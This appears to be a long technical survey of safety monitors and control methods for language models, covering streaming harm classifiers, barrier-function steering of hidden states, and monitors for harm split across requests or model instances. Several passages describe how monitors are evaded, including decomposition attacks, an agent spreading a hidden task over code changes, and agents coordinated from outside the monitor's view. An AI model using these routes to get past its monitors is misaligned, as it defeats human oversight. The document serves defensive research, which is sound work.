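Even a perfect reading of the first state would not give perfect predictions. If H is 0.3 after the first token, the best possible guess is "harmless", which is wrong 30% of the time. ForeSight's errors can therefore come from the classifier reading the state badly or from the outcome not yet being determined. Sampling many answers from the same first token would separate these causes, because the share of harmful answers would show how uncertain the outcome still was.

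The first token probably indicates whether the model is about to refuse or comply, which determines the outcome for many openly harmful requests. Wang and colleagues report false alarms on safe answers to sensitive prompts, which suggests that the state partly reflects the request. A classifier trained on one benchmark also did worse on the other four, with average F1 scores between 42 and 59 on Llama. These results are unsurprising for such an early forecast, but they give little reason to expect the first state to predict a combination of facts the model has yet to write.

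### Classifiers that score the response as it appears

A monitor can update its forecast of harm with every new token. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic fine-tuned a language model to do this. The model learns to predict the full response's label from each prefix, with a cross-entropy loss at every token. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the prediction that minimizes this loss is the probability that a response starting with that prefix is labelled harmful, given the mixture of texts in the training data.

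During training, however, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace the prediction at each token with the highest prediction so far. This matches how the classifier is used, where a single score above the threshold permanently stops the output. But the highest score so far can never fall, whereas H has to return to 0 in every text that ends harmlessly, so the final score is better understood as a trigger for stopping the output than as a probability.

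An early version refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Human testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a single method that would get this version to give detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded. An improved system, which also checks inputs, refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation. It blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers, but human testers did not attack it.

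Cunningham and colleagues address the contradictory labels directly. They point out that if a harmful and a harmless exchange share an opening, the ordinary loss pushes the prediction for the opening to 0.5. Their probe is a linear classifier on the hidden states of all layers, and it produces a score z_t at each token, averaged over the last 16 tokens. Instead of counting every position equally, they give the loss at position t the weight

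w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s/τ),

where τ is set to 1. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −5. The probe can give the shared opening a low score at almost no cost, as long as it gives a high score somewhere later in the harmful exchange. In a harmless exchange, a high score anywhere is expensive.

As τ approaches zero, only the highest-scoring position in each exchange affects the loss. The training goal is then at least one alarm in every harmful exchange and none in any harmless one, which is what a per-state constraint has to achieve. This removes the need to label individual states, but it still fails if every state of a harmful exchange also occurs in harmless ones, because an alarm at any of those states would also be a false alarm in a harmless exchange.

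Averaging over 16 tokens reduces false alarms from isolated high scores, but it can also hide a harm that a single token completes. If that token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, on the harmless side. The probe can still detect the harm if later hidden states also record that the harmful combination is complete. In use, a running average replaces the 16-token window, so the monitor carries forward a single number that summarizes the earlier scores.

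The final system passes an exchange to a larger classifier only when the probe marks it as suspicious, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. It used about one fortieth as much compute as the classifier that reads every input and output together. In roughly 1,700 hours of testing, attackers found one serious vulnerability. The attacks concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so these results are little evidence of how the probe would handle private facts or missing medical warnings.

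### Early and late alarms

Earlier alarms let less harm through but stop more harmless texts. StreamGuard's developers measured this trade-off by changing how they combined the scores of the 16 continuations into a training target. The table compares three versions on 813 harmful responses and a separate set of harmless responses that resemble harmful ones. An alarm is on time if it comes before the end of the first sentence that annotators marked as harmful.

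| Training target | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms on harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average score | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Training on the highest score makes the monitor react to the worst plausible continuation, so it intervenes earlier and raises more false alarms. But in 91% of the harmful responses, the marked sentence is the first one, so the test provides little evidence about harm that builds up over several paragraphs.

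When a response is harmful because it lacks a warning, even an exact forecast may rise late. If the model adds the warning 99% of the time, H stays near 0.01 until the end token appears without the warning, then jumps to 1. The system can still block the end token, just as it can withhold the week in the house example. Step-by-step instructions are harder to handle, because a reader who already has nine of ten steps may guess the last.

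Holding back the newest tokens until the monitor has checked them, called buffering, helps with delays of this kind. If a model writes 50 tokens per second, a buffer of 100 tokens delays the answer by two seconds. The reader sees none of the harmful text if the alarm comes within 100 tokens of the first harmful token. No buffer shorter than the response can guarantee this when the harm is spread across the whole text. Errors in the surrounding software can also let harmful text through, even if every token is checked before release. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, a programming error let attackers receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm, and one attack looked completely successful until the researchers found the error.

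More detailed labels also help. An annotator can mark the harmful span, or a judge can mark the point at which a response becomes harmful, so that the text before it counts as safe. Li and colleagues took the first approach, labelling individual words. Marking words is misleading when the harm comes from a combination of facts, because the week is harmless without the address. The label should instead go on the first bad prefix, which ends where the combination is complete. A bad prefix stays bad whatever follows, so a judge can find the first one in a 1,000-token response by binary search, checking about ten prefixes. Each check is harder than judging a finished text, because the judge has to decide whether any continuation could still make the text harmless. For an omission, the first bad prefix is the finished text itself, so marking it adds nothing to the response-level label.

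## Checking what a guarantee about hidden states proves about text

Once training has produced a boundary between safe and unsafe hidden states, a controller has to keep the states on the safe side while the model writes. Several research groups use barrier functions for this, because in robotics a barrier function comes with a proof that the machine will never leave its safe region. Their papers on language models also contain proofs. Before we use one as evidence that a text is harmless, we need to know which quantity it bounds and under what assumptions.

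### Barrier functions and forward invariance

A barrier function b assigns a number to every state, and the safe set C consists of the states where this number is zero or more. For the water tank, b can be the distance from the water up to the painted line. The controller limits how fast b may fall:

ḃ ≥ −α · b,

where ḃ is the rate of change of b and α is a positive constant. Suppose α is 0.5 per minute. When the water is 10 cm below the line, it may rise by at most 5 cm per minute, and when it is 2 cm below, by at most 1 cm per minute. The permitted speed falls to zero at the line, so the water never crosses it.

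The condition implies that b · e^{αt} never decreases, so b(t) ≥ b(0) · e^{−αt}. If b(0) is nonnegative, b(t) therefore stays nonnegative. In control theory, a set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it, and b is a control barrier function if, at every state, some available control satisfies the condition.

In practice, the barrier usually works as a filter. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes a filter that checks each command before a machine carries it out. If the command would violate the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that does not.

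The guarantee requires both a correct model of how the state moves and continuous control. If the tank's controller acts only once every three minutes, a permitted rise of 5 cm per minute takes the water from 10 cm below the line to 5 cm above it. Hidden states also move in jumps, one per token.

### How BarrierSteer corrects a hidden state

BarrierSteer, the method of Tran and colleagues, uses four small neural networks as barriers. Each maps the hidden state at layer 20 to one number, and the safe set is the region where all four numbers are non-negative. In the networks' training data, each hidden state has the same label as the whole response it came from.

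BarrierSteer takes the difference between the newest hidden state and the previous one, u₀ = h_t − h_{t−1}, as the uncorrected movement. It does not try to predict the model's next hidden state, which is difficult. It then assumes that the controller can replace u₀ with any movement u, written in control theory as ḣ = u, with a time step of 1. This assumption has some basis, because the program can overwrite the hidden state with any values.

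If any barrier is negative at h_t, the controller looks for the movement nearest to u₀ that satisfies the barrier condition:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇b_k(h_t) · u + α · b_k(h_t) ≥ 0 for every k.

The gradient ∇b_k points in the direction in which b_k rises fastest. Minimising a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program. The corrected state is h_{t−1} + u, and the model continues its forward pass from this state.

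Suppose the hidden state is a single number and b(h) = h, so the gradient is 1. The previous state is 0.2 and the new one is −0.5, a movement of −0.7. With α = 0.5, the condition on the movement u is u + 0.5 · (−0.5) ≥ 0, so u must be at least 0.25. The permitted movement nearest to −0.7 is 0.25, so the corrected state is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, which is in the safe set.

Most of this correction comes from returning to the previous state. A step of 0.25 from −0.5 would reach only −0.25. With α = 0.01, the step shrinks to 0.005 and the corrected state is 0.205, which is still safe because the previous state was safe. If the previous state had been −0.4, even α = 0.5 would give −0.15, which is unsafe.

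A quadratic program with many constraints is slow to solve at every token, so Tran and colleagues merge the barriers into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) · ln Σ_k exp(−κ · b_k(h)).

B is never larger than the smallest b_k, so every barrier is non-negative whenever B is. The constant κ controls how closely B approximates the smallest barrier. With four barriers and κ = 100, the two differ by at most 0.014. A single constraint has an explicit solution, which moves h_t along the gradient of B just far enough to meet the condition. The correction took 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 191 milliseconds for the search that SaP uses.

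### What the theorem covers

Theorem 1 in Tran and colleagues' paper assumes that the barriers are smooth and that the one-step model of movement is accurate near the current state. Under these assumptions, the corrected movement satisfies the barrier condition for B, so a state inside the merged safe set stays inside. For a state outside, the violation shrinks at each step to at most e^{−α} times its previous size, which is a reduction of at least about 1% per token when α = 0.01.

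The proof assumes that the state moves continuously from the newest state, while the program takes one finite step from the previous state. With a curved boundary, this difference can leave the corrected state outside the safe set. Let b(h) = 1 − h², so the safe set runs from −1 to 1, and suppose the state jumps from 0.9 to −1.5. At −1.5, b is −1.25 and its gradient is 3, so with α = 0.5 the condition requires 3u ≥ 0.625, or u ≥ 0.208. The smallest correction that satisfies the condition gives a state of 0.9 + 0.208 = 1.108, which is outside the safe set even though the previous state was inside it. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a state may not be in the safe set after one correction.

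BarrierSteer also acts later than the filter on the tank, which slows the water before it reaches the line. Its algorithm does not change the hidden state while all barriers are non-negative, however quickly the state is approaching the boundary, so it pulls states back only after they have crossed.

Tran and colleagues state that BarrierSteer does not provide a worst-case safety guarantee, and that its guarantees apply to latent representations (hidden states) and not directly to generated text. They explain that a barrier trained on finite data cannot certify every possible run, and that the layers after the controlled one, together with the choice of tokens, can still turn a safe-looking hidden state into unsafe text.

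### Measured results and their price

The main experiments use HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests with standard methods for disguising them. Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on 320 requests and tested them on 80 others. Nine kinds of attack appear in both training and testing, while a tenth, which adapts to the defended model, appears only in testing. Attack success is the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer.

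On Ministral-8B, average success over the nine known kinds of attack fell from 51.19% to 0.83%, compared with 23.91% for SaP under the same conditions. On Gemma-2-9B, it fell from 19.5% to zero. The adapted attacks were much harder to stop on Gemma, where they still succeeded 53% of the time (with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs), down from 70%. On Llama2-7B, their success fell from 72% to 1.6%.

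The table shows the effect of increasing the steering strength α. "Refused" is the share of harmless prompts in XSTest that the model declined to answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Model | α | Known attacks | Adapted attacks | Refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | none | 51.2% | 74.0% | 20.4% | 64.7% | 64.2% |
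| Ministral-8B | 0.1 | 0.8% | 19.6% | 21.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.2 | 0.3% | 11.3% | 68.3% | 55.8% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | none | 23.9% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.01 | 0.7% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.0 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | none | 19.5% | 70.0% | 28.0% | 71.9% | 74.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1 | 0.0% | 53.0% | 32.0% | 71.9% | 73.7% |
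| Gemma-2-9B | 1.0 | 0.0% | 67.0% | 34.2% | 65.3% | 67.2% |

Doubling α on Ministral more than tripled its refusals and removed most of its mathematical ability. Qwen's GSM8K score had already halved at the weaker setting. Raising α did not make Gemma any more resistant to the adapted attacks.

The paper gives α as 0.01 for its main comparison, but the figures for Ministral, Gemma and Llama match the rows for 0.1 in its appendix. This matters to anyone reproducing the results, because at 0.01 the adapted attacks on Gemma succeeded 73% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence.

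Another experiment suggests that Theorem 1 is only loosely connected to the measured effect, since the theorem applies equally to every value of κ but the results varied widely with κ. Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers on Qwen2-1.5B, one for each category of harm, and merged them. The unsteered model gave harmful answers to 22.77% of the test prompts. The merged barrier reduced this to 0.86% with κ = 0.01 but only to 9.02% with κ = 5, which was worse than the 4.74% average for single barriers.

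The low rate may be due in good part to the size of the correction. By the formula for B, with 14 barriers and κ = 0.01, B is at least ln(14)/0.01 ≈ 264 below the average of the individual barriers. Unless that average is above 264, B is negative, and the controller requires a correspondingly large correction as soon as any one barrier is violated. At κ = 5, this minimum gap is only about 0.5. Tran and colleagues report only the harmful rate for this experiment, so we can't tell how useful the answers remained. But combining the barriers seems to help by itself, because a quadratic program that kept all 14 constraints separate had a harmful rate of 1.82%.

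### Guarantees about other kinds of state

SaP also works on one hidden state at a time. It tests its linear inequalities on a longer vector of features, z = g(h), which it computes from the state h. In the notation of *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), which builds on SaP, the safe region is

S = ⋂_k { z : φ_k · z ≤ ξ_k },

where each φ_k is the direction of one wall and ξ_k is its position. SaP's search for the nearest allowed state assumes nothing about how states move from token to token.

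Chen and colleagues justify the shape of this region with a theorem by Lindner and colleagues (2024) about policies, or ways of choosing actions. The theorem describes each policy by the expected total of its features over a whole run, with later steps counting less. If several policies are safe, any policy whose expected total is a weighted average of theirs is also safe, because costs are linear in these totals and an average of costs below the limit is itself below the limit. A single hidden state is not an expected total over a run, so the theorem only motivates the polytope. Chen and colleagues prove nothing comparable about the hidden states that SaP corrects.

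CBF-LLM, a method by Miyaoka and Inoue, applies the barrier to the text itself. The state is the text so far, and a text classifier supplies the barrier. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes this kind of filter as removing undesirable words so that the text stays within a safety constraint, such as a toxicity threshold.

This choice removes the problem of unknown dynamics, since appending token v to text x always gives exactly the text xv. A barrier condition for text can take the form

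b(xv) ≥ (1 − α) · b(x), with α between 0 and 1.

If b(x) is non-negative, so is b(xv), and this holds exactly at every step. The controller tests each candidate token before the reader sees it. It needs at least one acceptable candidate at every step, and it must run the classifier on each candidate it considers, which takes a lot of compute. The guarantee covers the classifier's score on the actual text. Whether a low-risk score means the text is harmless still depends on the classifier.

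*Stopping LLMs from going rogue* (Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada, 2025 IEEE Conference on Decision and Control) takes a more theoretical approach. It replaces the layers of a transformer with a continuous flow and treats depth as time. The state consists of the vectors of all tokens, and a toxicity classifier scores the last one. The controller can change only the first token, a prefix added for this purpose, which influences the last token through attention. The controller has to act early enough because it can change the toxicity score only by changing its acceleration.

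According to *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, the main result is that, under mild technical assumptions, the classifier is a control barrier function for almost every choice of the model's weights. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, which extends the method, notes that the weights for which this fails have measure zero for each fixed moment and arrangement of tokens, but may differ from one arrangement to another. A guarantee for a particular trained model therefore requires verifying the condition across the whole region in which the model will operate.

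Singh and colleagues keep this model and add a margin. Let m be the toxicity threshold minus the current score. The earlier method keeps m at or above zero, while theirs keeps it above a positive margin ε by means of a barrier Lyapunov function, such as

V(m) = ln( m / (m − ε) ).

With ε = 0.1, V is 0.41 at m = 0.3 and 4.6 at m = 0.101, and it grows without limit as m approaches the margin ε. The controller keeps V bounded, so m cannot reach ε. The theorem guarantees that m never falls below the smaller of its starting value and a chosen target, provided that the starting state meets a condition on how fast m is changing and the state stays in a region where the controller can influence the score.

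The guarantee covers only the toxicity score in this idealised model, which leaves out the discrete layers, finite precision, causal attention and random sampling of real transformers. Because depth is the time variable, "never" refers to a single pass through the layers, and generating the next token requires another pass.

Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle, a case small enough to check every assumption. The median closest approach to the toxicity threshold was 0.340, compared with 0.080 for the earlier method. No run crossed the threshold, but 1.3% of the 150 runs breached the margin, so the strict guarantee did not hold. The theorem assumes continuous control, and Singh and colleagues suggest that the simulation's time steps caused the breaches. The average control effort rose from 0.43 to 24.2.

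| Method | State | Proven result |
|---|---|---|
| SaP | Newest hidden state at one layer | None for corrected states |
| BarrierSteer | Newest hidden state at one layer | Learned barrier satisfies a local condition, under the assumed movement |
| CBF-LLM | Text so far | Classifier's score on the text stays in bounds, while an acceptable token exists |
| Conference paper of 2025 | Vectors of all tokens in a continuous model | Toxicity score of the last vector stays below a threshold |
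| Barrier Lyapunov filter | Vectors of all tokens in a continuous model | The same score stays below the threshold by a margin, within a certified region |

### From an invariant set to a harmless text

None of these results is directly about harm. Each guarantees that a learned or given score stays within bounds, so the guarantee covers harmful text only if the score correctly reflects whether the text is harmful.

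SaP's classifier made errors even on its own test data. Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of about 91% for Llama2-7B and Ministral-8B, and 84% for Qwen2-1.5B. An ordinary neural network with as many parameters reached 97%, 93% and 88%. SaP is also trained on a kind of state that it never checks during steering. In Chen and colleagues' description, training uses the state at the end token, but the steering loop stops as soon as the model produces that token. *Representation Surgery* (2024), which steered models with fixed transformations learned from the last token of each sentence, reports a similar mismatch and gives it as a possible reason why the method fell short of the best results of its time.

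A safety margin helps only with errors of limited size. Singh and colleagues show that if a substitute classifier's score is never more than η from the true score, a margin of ε on the substitute leaves a margin of at least ε − η on the true score. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.03, the true score keeps a margin of at least 0.07. But a classifier that misses a harmful combination entirely may give it the same score as a harmless text, and a small η can't bound that error.

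Even if the score is right, random sampling can take the model out of the allowed region, because keeping a hidden state in that region does not set any token's probability to zero. Suppose the token that completes a harm has a probability of one in a million at each allowed state. A service that generates a billion tokens from such states would produce it about 1,000 times. The controller could detect the harm only after the model has chosen that token and processed it. If the harm is a missing warning, the end token completes it, and the model normally never processes the end token. A barrier on text avoids this delay because it tests tokens before appending them. Tran and colleagues always chose the most likely token in their evaluations, so their results don't measure the effect of random sampling.

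Correcting a hidden state also moves it away from the data the classifier learned from. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies whether any prompt could produce a steered hidden state without steering. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues build on Nikolaou and colleagues' injectivity theorem to prove that adding a random vector to a model's hidden states almost surely moves them to points that no prompt produces. The same is true of a common kind of steering vector, the difference between the average states of two sets of prompts. Someone could choose a vector that makes one steered state match a natural one, but the next states would almost surely differ from natural ones.

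They also tried to recover prompts from hidden states in three small models. The SipIt algorithm recovered every prompt from the natural states and failed at the first token on all the steered ones. The token whose state was closest to a steered state was usually the one in the original prompt, so steering had not moved the state towards that of another prompt.

The theorems do not strictly apply to BarrierSteer, because they cover fixed vectors and BarrierSteer computes a new correction for each state. They also rule out only exact matches between steered and natural states, so a steered state might still lie close enough to a natural one that the model behaves the same way. Mishra and colleagues leave that question to future work.

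The concern remains plausible for BarrierSteer and SaP, because both classifiers learned from natural states and must extrapolate to score corrected ones. The correction also makes classifier errors more likely to matter, because it moves the state in whatever direction raises the score. If the classifier wrongly scores a nearby region as safe, the controller may steer the state into that region. The visited-state test doesn't address this concern, because it covers only the states of texts that the model writes without interference. Checking a corrected state requires seeing what the model writes from it.

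A harmful combination can appear in the text even when none of these failures occurs. If every hidden state in the house example lies in the safe set, the theorem's guarantee holds and the controller never intervenes, but the finished text still contains both facts. A better model of the dynamics or a larger α would not change this.

### What the fall in measured harm supports

Defenders of these methods can reply that the proofs were never the main evidence. Tran and colleagues describe their goal as steering responses towards an approximate safe set, and by that standard BarrierSteer works well. On requests it had not seen in training, it nearly eliminated harmful answers under the nine known kinds of attack. It also reduced the success of adapted attacks on all four models. Few security measures come with a proof, and a defence that stops most attacks while adding only 2.4 milliseconds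 per corrected token is valuable.

The direction that the barrier supplies for each state evidently matters too. In an experiment on Gemma, Tran and colleagues used the same learned barriers only to decide when to intervene, and then applied a fixed correction. Attack success was 18.2% with one fixed correction and 12.5% with another, compared with zero for BarrierSteer.

This is good evidence that the learned region is related to harm in requests like those in HarmBench. It supports the claim that fewer answers are harmful on this population of prompts, with these models and settings, but not a claim about every text. Even zero harmful answers to 80 independent requests would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to 3.7%.

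The measure of harm in the experiments adds some uncertainty, because the same HarmBench classifier labelled the training responses and judged the test responses. Any kind of harm it overlooks is missing from both the barrier and the reported failures. A low attack success rate can also come from damage to the model. At α = 1, none of the known attacks on Ministral succeeded, but the model solved only 5.8% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 64.2% without steering.

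The HarmBench tests start from requests for harmful behaviour, and a hidden state may reflect such a request from the first token of the answer. Success on these tests is therefore weak evidence about texts that are harmful as a whole but whose prompt and individual sentences are all harmless.

The barrier values allow a more direct test. A researcher can record them at every token, have an independent judge read the finished texts, and look for a harmful text whose barrier values were never negative. One such text would refute the claim for that model and safe set. The adapted attacks on Gemma, which succeeded 53% of the time, would be a good place to start. The published results count these successes but do not include the barrier values during them, so they do not show whether the controller failed to keep the states in the safe set or the safe set itself allowed the harm.

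## Judging harm spread over separate model instances

The tests so far apply to the text of a single run. Suppose someone asks one model instance for the address of a house and another for the week its owners are away. Each finished text is harmless on its own, and every hidden state in both runs could lie in a safe set that is exactly right for single texts. But the person who reads both texts knows where and when to break in. To judge this case, we need the joint trace, which is the traces of several instances treated as one object.

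### When separate checks are enough

Let x be the text from one instance and y the text from the other. One check reads only x, another reads only y, and the pair passes if both checks accept. If A is the set of texts the first check accepts and B the set the second accepts, a pair passes exactly when x is in A and y is in B. Separate checks can therefore pass all the harmless pairs and no others only if the harmless pairs are all the combinations of a text from one set with a text from another.

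**Claim.** Separate checks can accept every harmless pair and reject every harmful one if and only if, whenever (x, y) and (x′, y′) are harmless, (x, y′) is harmless too.

**Proof.** Suppose the checks are exact and the pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′) are harmless. Both pairs pass, so one check accepts x and the other accepts y′. The pair (x, y′) therefore passes too, and because the checks are exact, it is harmless. Conversely, suppose the condition holds. Let A contain every first text that occurs in some harmless pair, and let B contain every second text that does. Every harmless pair then passes. If (x, y′) passes, then x occurs in some harmless pair (x, y) and y′ in some harmless pair (x′, y′), so (x, y′) is harmless by the condition.

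| | y without the week | y with the week |
|---|---|---|
| x without the address | Harmless | Harmless |
| x with the address | Harmless | Harmful |

The house example fails the test because the text with the address and the text with the week are each harmless next to unrelated text, such as a weather report or a recipe, but harmful together.

The proof holds however good the checks are. Each could be a panel of experts who read the whole text, or a classifier with access to every hidden state of its run. In a single text, a history variable could carry the address forward until the week appeared. Here the week appears in a different run, whose history never included the address, so no record kept within that run can contain the address.

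Allowing the checks to reject a few harmless pairs hardly helps them catch harmful ones. Suppose they reject at most 1% of the harmless pairs that contain only the address and at most 1% of those that contain only the week. If the harmful pairs are made up of the same texts, the check on x and the check on y each reject at most 1% of them, so together they catch at most 2%. By the same argument, if a harm needs ten texts, each harmless without the others, the checks catch at most 10% of cases.

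Separate checks do work for a leaked password, because a pair of texts is harmless exactly when neither contains it. They can also stop every harmful pair in the house example if one check bans its fact, but then the cat-sitter can't find out which week to come.

### Joint traces and sets of runs

Checking both texts together is the same problem as checking one text. If we list the tokens of both runs in the order they appeared, the harm is an ordinary property of that joint trace. It is also a safety property, whose first bad prefix ends when the missing fact appears in either run. The four-valued record from the single-text example still works if both runs update the same record.

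We could also judge the model rather than two particular runs, by requiring that no two texts it can produce reveal both facts between them. Suppose one model can write only "a, end", another can write only "b, end", and a third can write either. The first two models meet the requirement and the third doesn't. A rule that judges one text at a time would have to accept both texts in order to accept the first two models, so it would also accept the third. The requirement is therefore not a property of single texts.

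The computer scientists Clarkson and Schneider studied such requirements as hyperproperties. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (2020) defines a trace property as a set of traces and a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) classifies some hyperproperties by k, the number of traces we may have to consider together. A trace property has a k of 1, while k is 2 for the requirement on the two facts because two texts are enough to show any violation.

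The best-known example is noninterference, a computer security requirement that a program's secret inputs have no effect on what an outsider can observe. We can show a violation only by comparing two runs that differ only in the secret but look different from outside. Other requirements need many more runs. In *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012), showing that a program breaks one q-bit limit on how much it may reveal takes up to 2^q + 1 runs, or nine runs for a 3-bit limit.

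Verification tools often check such requirements by self-composition, which runs k copies of the system side by side and treats them as one larger system. In *Property Directed Self Composition* (2019), a state of this larger system is a k-tuple of ordinary states. Checking the larger system for bad prefixes then covers harms that no single copy shows. By analogy, a safe set for two model instances would contain pairs of hidden states, one from each run. It could exclude a pair even if each of its states is allowed in other pairs.

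Self-composition is practical for two copies of a small program, but a language-model service has many runs to compare. A thousand conversations form 499,500 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion. Detecting a harm spread over three texts requires checking triples.

The requirement on the model is also too strict to be useful. A language model gives every token some probability, so every model can reveal both facts in two runs. Even a model that gave each fact only to people with a good reason to ask would violate the requirement by telling a plumber the address and a cat-sitter the week. The harm depends on whether both texts reach the same person, or people who work together, which can't be determined from the set of texts a model can produce. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) makes a related distinction, describing the security of programs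 through single traces but using sets of traces for protocols on networks.

### Where the parts meet

Instances that work together may exchange messages. If one instance sends the address to another that is about to write the week, the address enters the second instance's context as tokens. A single forward pass then covers both facts, so its hidden states can reflect the combination. The methods for single texts apply again, so a researcher can use matched texts in which the address arrives in a message to test whether the hidden states keep the necessary record.

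Two instances can exchange messages without either one seeing both the address and the week. One might tell the other only that the address is in a certain file, which the other never opens. The address might also arrive after the second instance has already given the user the week. A monitor could then detect the combination, but too late to prevent it.

Instances can also exchange messages without their operator's knowledge. If agents meant to work in isolation can all write to the same folder, one agent's findings can enter another's context, and a trace that looks harmless alone may have helped another run do harm. It is worth checking that runs cannot communicate before judging them one by one.

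If a person collects two texts from separate model instances, each containing one of the facts, no forward pass covers both facts. Even if the newest hidden state identifies the whole prefix of its own run, as the injectivity theorem suggests, it can't show what another instance has written for the same person.

The facts can also come together in a model that the provider cannot monitor. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can run, coordinate agents based on the stronger GPT-5.2. gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult computer-security exercises by itself, and 36.7% to 40.0% of them with the agents' help. It combined the partial results in its own context, while the monitor had access only to the GPT-5.2 agents' contexts. It therefore matters less to a provider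 whether the parts ever share a forward pass than whether they share one that the provider runs.

### Two reported cases of misuse

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against thirty targets around the world. According to Brown and colleagues' summary, a program outside the model divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, such as mapping a system or validating credentials. Anthropic later identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

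By this account, the parts came together outside the model, as they do when a person combines the texts. In the house example there is no harm until that happens, but some single traces in the campaign were already harmful, because mapping a company's systems without permission is part of a break-in. These traces were hard to recognise because a security tester with permission might ask for the same thing. Combining the sessions gave Anthropic better evidence of this harm.

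*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a case closer to the house example. People applying for remote jobs under false identities used language models to draft cover letters and answer interview questions. The harm lies in what the applicant does with all the answers, since a cover letter does no harm by itself and honest applicants ask for the same help.

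### Monitors with a record of one conversation

The simplest way to extend a monitor's record is to include all the requests in a conversation. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues created DecomposedHarm in 2025 to test monitors on harmful tasks that a user splits into requests that look harmless. Its agent tasks include 582 harmful sequences, each with three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless ones. The researchers' sequential monitor is a language model that rereads the conversation so far after each new input and estimates whether the requests together serve a harmful goal.

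Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, used a language model to turn these sequences into complete conversations with tool calls. They tested whether a monitor flagged a harmful conversation and whether its first flag was on time, meaning between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that achieved the overall goal. The table shows results with Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open-weight model from Google, as the monitor. Each monitor was allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

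| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag on time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, for a harmful goal | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, for a harmful latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious quotations that a model extracts from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| All inputs so far, with a prompt from the DecomposedHarm paper | 94.4% | 13.6% |

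Access to earlier messages clearly helped. But a monitor that read only the current message already flagged 78.4% of the harmful conversations, so most of them contained at least one message that looked suspicious by itself. The benchmark therefore tests for both harmful messages and harmful combinations of messages. A set in which no single message was suspicious would better test the situation in the house example.

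Most of the badly timed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues examined a sample of 21 and found that many came at preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and that in one case nothing harmful had yet appeared. In the terms used earlier, the monitors responded to a high harm probability before any bad prefix existed. The monitors also flagged refusals. In one test, the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have committed to something harmful. For most of the models used as monitors, the monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations.

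The timing figures are somewhat uncertain. A language model marked where harm began, and two models chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of the 40 conversations checked. The researchers also used the test data to choose the best threshold for timing. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the on-time share for Gemma fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

A monitor can miss a gradual attack even when it sees more of the history. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed it. The one that caught it tracked the build-up of suspicious signs, much as a history variable records the relevant facts about earlier steps.

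The record must also cover the right participants. In another part of the benchmark, the harmful instruction came from an outside source, such as an email the agent read. When the monitor judged the whole conversation for a harmful goal in these cases, its AUROC was 0.52, hardly better than guessing. When it judged the agent's latest action instead, its AUROC rose to 0.985.

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TurnGate, a method that examines a candidate response before the user receives it. The goal is to find the earliest turn at which delivering the response would make the accumulated conversation sufficient for a harmful action. In the house example, such a monitor would allow the address and withhold the week. It would also avoid flagging a conversation too early because of a suspicious topic, provided it can recognise when the user has enough information.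 Like the other monitors described so far, it can do this only if both requests are in the conversation it examines.

### Monitors with a record across conversations

A user can open a new conversation for each part of a task, so Brown and colleagues (2025) kept a record for each user. A classifier scores every request for harmfulness, and the system keeps the user's 30 highest-scoring requests. After each new request, a language model judges from this list whether the user is pursuing something harmful.

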